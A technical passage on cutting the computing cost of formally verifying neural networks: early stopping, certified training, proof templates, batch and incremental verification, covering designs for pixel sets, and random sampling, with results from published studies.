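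Before raising the limit, it makes sense to try a different verifier on a few unresolved properties. König ran five CPU-based verifiers with their default settings on 2,500 robustness properties of ReLU networks that classify handwritten digits. Together, the verifiers solved 1,913 of the properties, but only 42 were solved by all five. One weak verifier is enough to make the second number small, but König also found that the best verifiers often solve different properties.

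### Stopping queries that will probably time out

A single limit treats all queries alike, although some show early on that they won't finish. Kaulen and colleagues developed a method to recognise them:

1. Run a training set of queries up to the full limit and record their progress every 10 seconds.
2. For each of these checkpoints, train a classifier to predict which queries will time out.
3. In the main run, stop a query as soon as the classifier is more than 99% confident that it will time out.

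Some of the classifier's inputs are available at the start, such as the first bounds on the output and the number of unstable neurons. The others describe the progress of branch and bound, including the number of cases, the share already proved and the current bounds.

Kaulen and colleagues tested the method on three verifiers with a limit of 600 seconds. It reduced the running time by 64% on average and resolved almost as many properties. Among queries that ran for more than 10 seconds, it recognised 84% of the timeouts and wrongly stopped 5% of the queries that would have finished. Some of the results for α,β-CROWN were:

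| Benchmark | Queries | Resolved normally | Resolved with early stopping | GPU-hours normally | GPU-hours with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 500 | 251 | 251 | 41.9 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 361 | 360 | 24.7 | 4.9 |
| Fully connected digit classifier | 960 | 868 | 868 | 31.4 | 22.0 |
| Small convolutional digit classifier | 980 | 979 | 969 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The last row shows how the method can fail. Only one query timed out in the normal run, so the classifier had almost no examples of timeouts to learn from, and it stopped ten queries that would have finished. There was also very little time to save.

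A shorter time limit can sometimes save nearly as much time without a classifier. In the vision-transformer benchmark, the 249 timeouts took 41.5 of the 41.9 hours, so the 251 resolved queries averaged only about five seconds each. A one-minute limit would have kept at least 90% of the resolved queries and reduced the total to less than five hours. For the fully connected digit classifier, resolved queries averaged more than a minute, so the same limit would have lost many of them, and early stopping is more useful in cases like this.

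The reported savings don't include the time needed to produce the training data. Kaulen and colleagues simulated early stopping on recorded runs and trained each classifier on four fifths of the queries, all of which had run until they finished or reached the full time limit. In a project with 50,000 queries left, 1,000 full runs for training would add little time. With 500 queries, producing the training data could use up much of the saving.

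Stopping a query early leaves its property unresolved. The program should record these properties separately from ordinary timeouts, so engineers can rerun a random sample of the stopped queries and find out how many would have finished.

### Making the network easier to verify

If too many properties still reach the last stage, the engineers can change the network. A smaller network has fewer neurons that can be unstable, so its bounds are usually tighter. Certified training also helps. It reduces the error at the data points, as ordinary training does, but also reduces an upper bound on the worst error in a region around each point. It therefore tends to produce networks with tight bounds that are fast to compute.

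Both methods can reduce accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list the accuracy of four networks from Kaulen's benchmark. These networks received certified training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved robustness within 1,000 seconds.

| Perturbation size | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
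|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Narrow | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | Narrow | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At the smaller perturbation size, the narrow network is 1.8 percentage points less accurate than the wide one, but it has less than half as many timeouts and a higher certified accuracy. Its advantage is that the verifier can prove more of its robustness in the available time. It isn't necessarily more robust, because if every property that timed out were true, the wide network would reach a certified accuracy of 74.6% and the narrow one 72.6%.

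Training for the larger perturbation reduces the timeouts much further, but lowers the narrow network's accuracy by 26 points. Engineers should therefore train for the perturbation the requirement specifies, without a large safety margin.

For a network that estimates a number, certified training can also produce a useless estimator that passes every stability proof, such as one that always gives the same output. Engineers need to check accuracy separately, or verify properties that require the output to respond to a real change.

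Longer training can also slow verification. In the Airbus study, the network trained for 500 epochs took 19 times as long to verify as the one trained for two, and was no more stable. Ducoffe and colleagues note that longer training improves accuracy until the network starts to overfit, so the engineers have to weigh that gain against the extra verification time. They can do this early by training several candidates and running the first two stages on 1,000 properties for each. At 10 milliseconds per check, this takes at most 20 seconds per candidate and shows how many properties each would leave for the complete verifier.

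### Recognising problems in the logs

An average running time can hide a configuration error, so the engineer should also look at how the times are distributed. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, α,β-CROWN took 7.6 to 8.0 seconds on each of a long series of easy ACAS Xu queries. Times this uniform suggest that fixed work, such as starting the program, takes up most of each run.

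It is sensible to repeat a random sample of the quickest proofs with a second verifier, because very quick verdicts can be wrong. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), which tested a group of verifiers with a limit of 900 seconds, nearly all the wrong verdicts came in the first few seconds. Almost a third of the inconclusive answers also came that early, because many tools rejected the problem.

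Other problems leave similar traces:

| Sign in the logs | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The complete verifier quickly refutes many properties that passed the attack stage | The attack is too weak | Use more steps or more starting points |
| The linear bounds settle few properties | The bounds are too loose, or the network is hard to verify | Try tighter bounds, then a smaller network or certified training |
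| Memory use or query times rise steadily during a long run | The loaded program keeps data from earlier queries | Restart each worker after a few thousand queries |
| The GPU runs out of memory | The groups are too large | Use smaller groups |
| Many queries finish just before the limit | The limit is too short | Rerun a sample of the timeouts with a longer limit |
| No query finishes in the second half of the allowed time | The limit is too long | Shorten it |
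| Queries that the classifier stopped finish when rerun | It had too few or unsuitable training examples | Retrain it, or require more confidence |
| Almost every stability property is true, but the test error has risen | Training has made the network too insensitive to its inputs | Reduce the weight of certified training |

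## Reusing work between similar properties

Even in the staged procedure, the verifier starts each query from scratch. In the sensor-fault example, 160 queries concern the same data point with different sensors and perturbation sizes, so the verifier repeats much of the computation almost unchanged 160 times. Several methods reuse part of the work from one query in the next. Most of their measured gains range from none to a factor of four.

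### Proof templates

Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, introduced a method for incomplete verifiers. It relies on an effect they observed in trained networks: two input regions that barely overlap can lead to bounds at a later layer that lie one inside the other. A proof template is a set of bounds at such a layer from which the verifier has already proved the output condition. The method works as follows:

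1. Take a region around the data point in which every input may vary by the same amount, and search for the largest amount for which the verifier can prove the property.
2. Record the lowest and highest value of each neuron at a chosen layer.
3. Widen these intervals as far as the verifier can still prove the output condition from that layer onwards. (If the intervals alone are too loose for a proof, shrink them until it succeeds.)
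4. Store the result as a template.
5. For each later query, compute the bounds only up to the chosen layer. If they all lie inside the template, the property is true. If not, continue to the output as usual.

The two-neuron network from the first section illustrates this with the property y > −3.5. For x₁ in [0, 1] and x₂ in [−1, 1], interval propagation gives a in [0, 2] and b in [0, 1], so y is at least −3 and the property holds. The template is a wider version of these intervals, with the upper limits raised by 15% to 2.3 and 1.15. The property still holds for the template because y is at least −3.45.

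A later query might have x₁ in [1, 1.5] and x₂ in [−1.5, 0.7]. Most of this region lies outside the first one, but it gives a in [0, 2.2] and b in [0, 0.5]. Both intervals lie within the template, so the verifier can stop before it computes y. The proof is valid because every input in the new region leads to values of a and b for which the output is already known to be acceptable.

Fischer and colleagues tested templates on networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. One test required the label to stay the same when any patch of 2 by 2 pixels changes arbitrarily, which takes 729 queries for a 28 by 28 image. Templates made these checks 1.2 to 2 times as fast. Checks for small rotations combined with changes in contrast and brightness ran 1.6 to 2.9 times as fast with templates, and the gain was largest where Fischer and colleagues had split the range of changes most finely.

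Using more templates can make verification slower. On one digit network, a single template per layer matched 94.1% of the patches and reduced the time per image from 2.14 seconds without templates to 1.11 seconds. Four templates matched 95.0%, but making and checking them raised the time to 3.49 seconds.

A template also proves only one output condition. All queries around one image require a classifier to give the same label, but when a network estimates a number, the permitted range depends on the data point. For example, a template that guarantees a remaining life between 96 and 104 hours can prove a query that permits 96 to 106 hours, but not one that permits 105 to 115.

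### A cost model for templates

Das and colleagues give the expected time for a set of queries around one data point as

T = t_gen + r × (t_pref + t_match + (1 − ρ) × t_tail).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T | expected time for all the queries |
| r | number of queries around the data point |
| t_gen | time to make the templates, once |
| t_pref | time per query to compute bounds up to the template's layer |
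| t_match | time per query to compare these bounds with the templates |
| ρ | share of queries that fall inside a template |
| t_tail | time to finish a query that falls inside none |

Suppose that the network has L layers, the template is at layer k, and each layer takes the same time ν. Then t_pref is kν and t_tail is (L − k)ν. With m templates, t_gen is λmLν, where λ is the time to make one template as a multiple of the time for a full query. The comparison takes t_match = ηm, where η is the time to check one template. Without templates, the queries take rLν, and dividing this by T gives the speed-up:

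S = 1 / (1 + λm/r + ηm/(Lν) − ρ(L − k)/L).

The second and third terms are the overhead, and the last is the work that the matches save. If there is no overhead and every query matches (ρ = 1), the formula becomes

S = 1 / (1 − (L − k)/L) = L/k.

If a network has seven layers and the template is at layer 2, the verifier still has to compute the first two layers for each query, so the speed-up can't exceed 3.5, however similar the queries are.

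A template at layer 1 would raise the limit to 7, but fewer queries match there. Fischer and colleagues measured the effect for patches on a seven-layer digit network. They also calculated the speed-up that a perfect match rate would have given:

| Template at layer | Limit L/k | Calculated with every query matched | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 4.02 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.68 | 1.83 |
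| 3 | 2.3 | 2.01 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.62 | 1.49 |

The number of queries matters too, because the time taken to make the templates is spread across them. Suppose making one template takes as long as verifying 20 queries, 80% of the queries match at layer 2 of 7, and comparisons take no time. With 75,000 queries per data point, the speed-up is 2.3. With the 160 queries of the sensor-fault example, it is 1.8, and with 20 it is 0.7, so the templates would make verification slower.

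### Results for 750,000 queries per network

Das and colleagues tested templates on a much larger scale, with 12 networks of 1,400 to 8,448 neurons for the same two kinds of image. For each network, they produced 750,000 queries from 10 images, with a cap of 75,000 per image. The queries were for checking that changing any three pixels would not change the label. They came from two existing tools that cover many sets of three pixels with fewer, larger sets, as the next section explains. Das and colleagues ran each tool's queries with two incomplete verifiers, Box, which propagates intervals, and DeepZ, which also keeps some of the relations between neurons, for a total of 48 runs.

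Without templates, each run took between 2,890 and 8,752 seconds on a cloud machine with 12 processor cores and one GPU. That is about 4 to 12 milliseconds per query, with a mean of 7. At the mean rate, separately checking all 80 million sets of three pixels in a small image would take about six and a half days.

The speed is a poor indicator of how many properties the verifiers can prove. The share of queries proved ranged from 13% to 98.9%, depending mainly on how the network had been trained and on the verifier.

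The authors compared two ways of using templates. The earlier method always places one template at layer 2 and one at layer 3. Their own tool, FastCert, chooses the layers and the number of templates separately for each image. These are some of the results with DeepZ:

| Network | Proved | Matched, fixed layers | Speed-up, fixed layers | Matched, FastCert | Speed-up, FastCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
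| Digits, large, trained to withstand patches | 88.4% | 87.0% | 1.91 | 98.6% | 2.10 |
| Digits, ordinary training | 96.5% | 56.0% | 1.21 | 90.2% | 1.34 |
| Digits, trained on attacks | 92.6% | 0.5% | 0.91 | 88.7% | 1.17 |
| Photographs, convolutional, trained to withstand patches | 85.3% | 58.5% | 1.01 | 84.5% | 1.08 |
| Photographs, ordinary training | 54.3% | 0.0% | 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.99 |

With fixed layers, templates slowed verification by up to 14% when few queries matched. FastCert limited this slowdown to 4%. Over all 48 runs, FastCert was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier template method, and at best 2.10 times as fast as using no templates.

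A high match rate can still produce only a small speedup. On the digit network trained on attacks, FastCert matched 88.7% of the queries but sped up verification by a factor of only 1.17. After overhead, each match saved on average about a sixth of a query's time, which suggests that most matches came at late layers, where little work remained.

Based on the published times and speed-ups, all 48 runs took 70 hours in total without templates and would take about 59 with FastCert, a saving of 16%. The choice of verifier can affect the running time far more. On one digit network, DeepPoly, which uses sloping lines, took eight times as long as DeepZ, so the authors left it out of the study.

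### Predicting whether templates will help

Das and colleagues attribute the large differences between networks to the neurons that stay stable from one query to the next. If a query's bounds lie inside a template, every neuron that is unstable in the query is also unstable in the template. A template that covers many queries must therefore include all of their unstable neurons.

Suppose each query makes five of a layer's 200 neurons unstable. If they are always the same five, a template can leave the other 195 stable. If 30 queries each make a different set of five unstable, with no overlap, a template that covers all 30 queries has at least 150 unstable neurons, and its bounds will probably be too loose to prove anything.

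Joint stability is measured as the share of a layer's neurons that are stable in at least a given fraction of the queries. In most networks, few neurons in the first layer were stable across nearly all queries, and few queries matched a template there. Later layers had more jointly stable neurons and more matches. Networks with certified training generally did better than those with ordinary training. But joint stability is necessary for a match, not sufficient. On some photograph networks, many neurons in the early layers were jointly stable, yet almost no queries matched because the intervals differed too much in position or width.

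FastCert doesn't need to calculate joint stability. It tests templates directly on a sample of 200 queries per image:

1. Make one, two and four templates at each layer where they could save time.
2. Compute the bounds for the 200 queries and count how many fall inside a template.
3. Keep a layer only if the match rate is high enough to pay for the overhead.
4. If no layer passes, verify without templates.

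The minimum match rate follows from setting S = 1 in the cost model:

ρ_min = (λm/r + ηm/(Lν)) × L/(L − k).

With 10% overhead and seven layers, a template at layer 2 needs a match rate of at least 14%, and one at layer 6 needs at least 70%.

In the experiments, estimates from fewer than about 150 queries varied widely, while 200 queries were nearly always enough to decide whether to keep a layer. The test adds little computation when each image has 75,000 queries. When each data point has only 160, the test would take more computation than it could save, so it makes more sense to test a few data points and use the same layers for the rest.

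### Verifying similar data points together

Templates work best for many regions around one data point, but a requirement such as stability often gives one region around each of thousands of points. Fischer and colleagues also tested this case, making up to 25 templates per digit and layer from training images and using them on the 10,000 test images. At the smaller of two perturbation sizes, the best version matched 60.6% of the queries and cut verification time from 292 to 241 seconds, excluding the time to make the templates. If making them took two hours, they would save time overall only after about 1.4 million queries.

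*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) presents BaVerLy, a complete verifier that checks small groups of data points together. BaVerLy extends MIPVerify, which translates each query into a mixed-integer linear program.

BaVerLy first runs every data point through the network and records its activation pattern, a list with a 1 for each ReLU neuron that is active and a 0 for each that isn't. It then groups points with the same label whose patterns differ in few places. If a neuron is active for one point and inactive for another, it is certain to be unstable when the verifier analyses both regions together. Similar patterns therefore help to keep the joint problem small. The program verifies each group in four steps:

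1. It computes bounds for each region separately up to an intermediate layer.
2. From that layer on, it checks all the regions in one program, with a yes-no variable for each region.
3. If the solver finds no violation, the property is true for every region in the group.
4. If it finds one, the variable that equals 1 identifies the region. BaVerLy verifies this region alone, reusing its bounds, and continues with the rest of the group.

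A violation in step 4 may be false because the bounds at the intermediate layer include values that no input produces, so the region needs its own check.

The yes-no variables keep the regions apart, whereas a single box around all of them would also contain the inputs in between. In one test, the authors put such a box around the input regions of similar images of the digit 0. After 10 hours, this version had analysed about 75 of the 98 correctly classified images and proved at most two of them robust. The normal version settled all 98 in 1.4 hours.

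The best group size depends on the network and the data. BaVerLy learns this size during the run from the number of properties it proves per second. The maximum was four or eight points in the main tests. Choosing sizes at random made BaVerLy take 1.5 to 4.5 times as long.

The main tests used 100 images of one class at a time, for four classes and five networks:

| Network | ReLU neurons | Perturbation | One at a time | In groups | Speed-up |
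|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, medium convolutional | 5,704 | 0.03 | 118.3 h | 41.9 h | 2.8 |
| Digits, small convolutional | 3,604 | 0.05 | 8.3 h | 5.0 h | 1.7 |
| Digits, five layers of 100 | 500 | 0.03 | 57.2 h | 22.6 h | 2.5 |
| Digits, six layers of 100 | 600 | 0.03 | 74.8 h | 32.5 h | 2.3 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10), convolutional | 7,144 | 0.001 | 11.5 h | 5.5 h | 2.1 |

Each row is a total over the four classes. The average speed-up over the 20 tests was 2.3. The largest was 4.1, for images of the digit 1 on the network with 500 neurons, where the total time fell from about 24 hours to 6.

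For the first 100 test images, taken regardless of class, the speed-up was between 1.4 and 2.6, because each class had only a few images to group. With a very small perturbation, the time per image on the 500-neuron network was as little as a quarter of the time for a set of 10 images when the set had 1,000.

In the main tests, the baseline, MIPVerify, took an average of about 570 seconds per correctly classified image using eight processor threads, while BaVerLy took about 226 seconds. A current branch-and-bound verifier might be faster than either without any grouping, so a new project should include one in its pilot run. For a network that estimates a number, an engineer would also have to change the joint condition, because the permitted output differs from point to point.

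### Reusing impossible combinations in nested regions

A complete verifier can also reuse what it learns while splitting a problem into cases. Each time it rules out a case, it shows that a certain combination of active and inactive neurons can't produce a violation. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to store these combinations and skip them in later queries. It adds this to the verifier Marabou and reports speed-ups of up to 1.9 times.

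This reuse is valid only if the later query's input region lies inside the earlier one and no new outputs count as violations. Queries about two data points with separate regions can't share work this way. The method suits searches for the largest perturbation a network tolerates at one point, and grids in which engineers split the regions that fail.

A proof for the larger region also covers the smaller one, so the stored combinations are useful only if the earlier query timed out or returned a counterexample.

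### Reusing proofs after the network changes

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that speeds up the queries a project has to repeat after it changes a network's weights. The new network must have the same structure as the old one. IVAN stores the splits that branch and bound made on the old network and uses them as the starting point for verifying the new one, without assuming that the old proofs are still valid.

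In a finished proof with n final cases, the verifier computed bounds 2n − 1 times, once for each final case and once for each of the n − 1 cases it had to split. If the same splits work for the new network, the verifier can start from the n final cases, which saves almost half of the work. IVAN also removes splits that barely improved the bounds and gives priority to those that helped most. In a small example from the IVAN paper, a proof needed nine computations of bounds from scratch, five with the old splits, and three after this pruning.

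The authors tested IVAN on networks after quantisation to 16 and 8 bits:

| Network | Neurons | Speed-up, 16 bits | Speed-up, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| Digits, fully connected | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 |
| Photographs, convolutional | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 |
| Photographs, wide convolutional | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 |
| Photographs, deep convolutional | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 |

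The gain was smaller with 8-bit quantization, which changes the weights more than 16-bit does. It also came almost entirely from hard queries. On the fully connected digit network with 16 bits, the time for one query fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, while 83 easy queries sped up little or became slightly slower. IVAN therefore helps little with properties that linear bounds can prove without splitting.

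Ugare and colleagues expect the method to help after fine-tuning too, but these figures are only for quantised networks. If a network is retrained from new random weights, its neurons have no particular relation to those of the old network, so there is little reason to expect the old splits to help.

If only the weights of the last layer change, some proofs carry over without a new query. Suppose that the output is y = w·h, where h contains the values of the previous layer, and that the old proof guarantees a margin M between y and its limit. Changing the weights by e changes the output by e·h, which is at most ‖e‖ × ‖h‖. The property is therefore still true if

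‖e‖ × H ≤ M,

where H is an upper bound on ‖h‖ in the region. Ugare and colleagues prove a more general version for several outputs. If M is 2 hours of remaining life and H is 10, the proof survives any change with ‖e‖ up to 0.2. Checking this takes one multiplication per property, so engineers who plan to adjust the last layer should store M and H with each proof.

### How much a factor of two or three changes a budget

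Whether reuse is worthwhile depends on how far the project exceeds its time limit. The earlier example, with 64 workers, five days and a million properties, allowed 22 seconds per query. If queries in the pilot run average 50 seconds, a speed-up of 2.3 brings the project within its schedule. If they average 226 seconds, the project needs a speed-up of 10, which none of these methods reliably provides.

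Buying more computing time can also close a small gap. A million queries of 226 seconds each cost about $32,700 on the largest machine in the earlier table. A 2.3-fold speed-up would save about $18,500, which may be less than the cost of adapting a research tool and checking that its proofs are correct. A million queries of 7 milliseconds each take less than two hours in total, so a speed-up would save almost nothing.

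The time saved also depends on which stage is sped up. In the staged example, templates could speed up only the linear bounds, which took 2.6 of the 3,339 hours. A 2.3-fold speed-up of the last stage would save about 1,900 hours, so methods for complete verifiers are more promising in this example if their gains carry over to the hardest queries.

Avoiding repeated runs often saves more compute than speeding them up. If reuse halves the compute needed for every run after the first, ten full runs take as much compute as 5.5 runs without reuse. Testing the first nine versions on 1% of the properties, as described earlier, and running only the tenth in full takes as much as 1.09 runs.

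A constant-factor speedup achieves very little against growth in the number of properties. On a grid with five inputs, 2.3 times as many queries allow 11 intervals per input instead of 10. For a 28 by 28 image, going from three changed pixels to four multiplies the number of pixel sets by 195. A project facing this growth has to reduce the number of properties it checks.

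## Checking fewer properties

An engineer can run fewer queries without weakening the claim by choosing queries that each prove many properties. Larger input regions and covering designs both work this way. Random sampling and a narrower requirement can save far more time, but they weaken the claim.

### Merging neighbouring regions

If several properties have the same output condition, a proof for one box that contains all their input regions proves all of them. However, a larger box gives looser bounds, so the verifier may leave the merged query unresolved. It may also find a counterexample in a part of the box outside all the original regions. In both cases, the engineer must return to smaller regions.

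Suppose that a merged query replaces g properties, takes t_g seconds and succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the program verifies the g properties separately at t₁ seconds each. Merging saves time on average if

p > t_g / (g × t₁).

With 32 cells at 2 seconds each and a merged query that takes 20 seconds, more than 31% of the merged queries must succeed.

Merging works well for grids because neighbouring cells touch. It rarely works for separate data points with many inputs, as the earlier test with a single box around similar digit images showed. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen found that even the two closest images in a test set of handwritten digits differ by 0.33 in at least one pixel, on a 0-to-1 scale, while the permitted perturbation is typically much smaller.

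### Splitting only the regions that fail

The adaptive splitting described earlier for the Collins method also works here. The program starts with large regions, so the engineer doesn't have to guess the right size.

For example, suppose that a network with two inputs chooses between two advisories and switches from one to the other along the diagonal of a square input space. The engineer wants to know in which cells of a 32 by 32 grid the advisory is constant. The program starts with a 4 by 4 grid and cuts each failed region into four. If the verifier proves every region that the diagonal doesn't pass through, the result is:

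| Grid | Queries | Proved | Failed | Area still unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 16 | 12 | 4 | 25% |
| 8 × 8 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 12.5% |
| 16 × 16 | 32 | 16 | 16 | 6.3% |
| 32 × 32 | 64 | 32 | 32 | 3.1% |

The program settles all 1,024 cells with 128 queries. It proves 992 of them, most as part of larger regions, which gives the same guarantee as proving each cell separately.

The 32 cells on the diagonal fail at any resolution because the advisory changes inside them. Another round of splitting would halve the unproved area but double the number of failed regions. With five inputs, the boundary between two advisories is a four-dimensional surface, so each round multiplies the number of failed regions by about 16. The engineer therefore has to set a minimum region size or exclude the boundary from the start.

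### Clustering a collision-avoidance table

In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (2020), Irfan, Julian and colleagues excluded the boundaries and merged properties before verification. They trained 50 networks, each with five inputs and 150 ReLU neurons, to replace a 2 GB lookup table from a prototype of ACAS sXu, the version of ACAS Xu for small aircraft. Five of the networks could be replaced by constants because the table always gives the same advisory in those cases. That left 45 to verify.

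The training data for each network contain more than 810,000 table points. A separate robustness check around each point would take over 36 million queries for the 45 networks. Irfan and colleagues reduced this number as follows:

1. Group adjacent points with the same advisory into clusters.
2. Divide each cluster into boxes. A point joins an existing box if the enlarged box contains only points from the cluster. Otherwise it starts a new box.
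3. Check whether the network gives the expected advisory throughout each box. If not, split the box and check the parts, down to 5% of the range of each input.

The first two steps took up to 12 hours per network and produced 75,801 boxes on average, about a tenth of the number of points. That still makes about 3.4 million boxes for the 45 networks. As a proof of concept, Irfan and colleagues ran the third step on a random sample of 36,375, or about 1%, with the verifier Marabou:

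| Boxes | Processor threads per box | Time per box |
|---|---|---|
| 36,277 | 4 | median 3 s, mean 14 s |
| 95 | 8 | up to 2 hours |
| 3 | 96 | up to 45 minutes |

The mean of 14 seconds leaves out the 98 hardest boxes. The others took about 141 hours on four threads, and those 98 could have taken the equivalent of up to 434 more. Multiplying 14 seconds by 3.4 million boxes gives about 13,300 hours for the full set, but the total could be four times as high once the hardest boxes are included.

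The average network gave the expected advisory in 97.7% of the volume checked, and the worst in 67%. A proof for a box also covers the inputs between its table points. But proving every box would not prove the property for the whole input space, because each box ends at its outermost points, leaving a gap one table step wide before the next box. These gaps are intentional at the boundaries between advisories. Irfan and colleagues note that others occur elsewhere, which they left for future work. A box spanning ten table values in each of five inputs covers 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the combined volume of the box and its share of the gaps. With three values per input, it covers 13%.

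The same study also shows that larger cells may save little time. For a closed-loop analysis, Irfan and colleagues first used a grid of 6.86 million cells, which took about 3 hours per network and was inconclusive. A grid of 34.6 million cells, about five times as many, took about 4 hours and proved that the aircraft would not collide, assuming constant speeds, exact turn rates and an intruder that doesn't turn.

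### Covering designs for pixel sets

If no change to a set of pixels can alter the label a network gives an image, then changing only some of those pixels can't alter it either. A proof for a set of 30 pixels therefore covers all 4,060 sets of three pixels within it.

A covering design is a list of larger sets, or blocks, such that every set of t pixels lies inside at least one block. Suppose that an image has seven pixels and any two may change. There are 21 pairs, but these seven blocks contain them all:

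{1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {1, 6, 7}, {2, 4, 6}, {2, 5, 7}, {3, 4, 7}, {3, 5, 6}

Pixels 2 and 6, for example, are together in the fourth block. If the verifier proves robustness for all seven blocks, it needs seven queries instead of 21. If it fails only on {1, 2, 3}, it can check the pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} separately, which brings the total to ten.

Covering designs also help with sensor faults. In the earlier example, any two of 20 sensors could be wrong, which gave 190 pairs for each data point and perturbation size, or 1.52 million properties in total. A known design covers all pairs of 21 sensors with 21 blocks of five. Removing one sensor leaves 21 blocks of four or five that cover all pairs of the other 20, so the number of properties falls to 168,000. Each query then has up to five free inputs instead of two and is more likely to fail. But even if half the blocks fail and the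 program checks their pairs separately, it needs about 116 queries per data point and perturbation size instead of 190.

### How Calzone and CoVerD choose the blocks

Large blocks cover more sets but are harder to prove. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, describe how the verifier Calzone finds a compromise for each image:

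1. It tests 400 random pixel sets of each size up to 99 with a fast incomplete verifier, and records the time and the share proved.
2. From these figures, it calculates the sequence of block sizes with the lowest expected total time.
3. It verifies the blocks of a stored covering design and replaces each failed block with a covering of smaller ones.
4. If a block of only t pixels still fails, it runs a complete verifier.

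Given enough time, Calzone either proves robustness for every set of t pixels or finds a counterexample. But its designs are large. The number of blocks is on average four times the best general lower bound for four pixels, and eight times the bound for five.

Finite geometry provides much smaller designs, but only for certain numbers of pixels, and 784 isn't one of them. Shapira and colleagues therefore built a successor, CoVerD, which takes a design for a larger number of pixels and deletes the extra pixels from every block. If an image has only pixels 1 to 4, deleting 5, 6 and 7 from the seven blocks above leaves {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 4} and {3, 4}, plus three single-pixel blocks that CoVerD can ignore. The remaining blocks differ in size but still contain all six pairs.

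CoVerD predicts the running time of each candidate design before building it. For one image of a digit, with four pixels allowed to change, two of the 50 candidates were:

| Average block size | Blocks | Share proved at this size | Predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 292,561 | 94% | 21.2 minutes |
| 41 | 137,561 | 66% | 27.9 minutes |

The second design has fewer than half as many blocks, but more of them would fail and need splitting. CoVerD selected the first and proved robustness in 23.5 minutes on eight GPUs. It ran 659,326 queries, including those for the smaller blocks that replaced failed ones, instead of 15.6 billion.

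The saving grows with the number of pixels. These are the average numbers of queries to the fast verifier for digit images that CoVerD proved robust:

| Network | 3 pixels | 4 pixels | 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel sets to cover | 80 million | 15.6 billion | 2.4 trillion |
| Fully connected, trained on attacks | 46,566 | 3.5 million | – |
| Small convolutional | 20,693 | 615,419 | 3.1 million |
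| Small convolutional, trained on attacks | 9,937 | 171,848 | 1.7 million |

On images that proved robust, CoVerD was on average 2.8 times as fast as Calzone for four pixels and 5.1 times as fast for five. The 23.5-minute run still used about 3.1 GPU-hours for one image, so 1,000 similar images would take about 3,100 GPU-hours.

### Allowing fewer pixels in a block to change

CoVerD originally proved more than necessary because it let all the pixels in a block change at once. If the requirement was about changes to four pixels and a block contained 34, the proof had to cover changes to all 34. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) computes bounds that let only t pixels in each block change, where t is the number in the requirement.

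For a linear score, this means adding up only the t largest effects. Suppose five pixels can lower the score by at most 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, and the label changes if the score drops by 8. The block fails verification if all five pixels can change, because the score could drop by 11. If only two can change, the score drops by at most 7, which proves robustness. The tighter bounds made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest benchmarks, with a geometric mean of 3.16.

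*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) goes further by letting a query require only that at least a certain number of the changed pixels, rather than all of them, lie in one block. One query can then cover many more combinations. The verifier can also split a query by fixing the position of one changed pixel at a time. It samples such queries to predict which combination of the two methods will be fastest for each image.

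Deng and colleagues tested it on 13 networks, leaving out images with a known counterexample. The time limit was 30 minutes per image, or an hour for the largest network:

| Pixels that may change | Images | Proved by FocusBranch |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 |
| 4 | 849 | 839 |
| 5 | 740 | 641 |
| 6 | 646 | 367 |

For five pixels, CoVerD proved 375 of the 740 with the tighter bounds and 100 without them. On four small networks trained to withstand pixel changes, FocusBranch needed half a second or less per image for three pixels, compared with the 22 hours calculated earlier for checking all the sets separately. A huge number of sets is therefore not enough reason to reject a pixel requirement.

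The times rise quickly for harder networks. For the one network that classifies colour photographs, FocusBranch completed the proof for four of five images with t set to three, taking about five minutes each. All the images in these tests had at most 32 by 32 pixels, so the results don't show whether the method would work at 224 by 224. A completed proof covers every choice of t pixels in one image, but it is not evidence about any other image.

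### Verifying a random sample

If the project can't afford to check every property even after merging, it can verify a random sample and make a statistical claim about the full set. Suppose that a share p of all the properties would fail. The probability that n randomly chosen properties include no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If all n sampled properties pass, the engineer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failing share of the full set is below about 3/n. This is the rule used earlier for timeouts in a pilot run, but it now supports a safety claim instead of a cost estimate.

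| Sample, with no failures | Failing share is below | Processor-hours at 226 s each | Possible failures among a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 19 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 188 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,883 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 18,833 | 10 |

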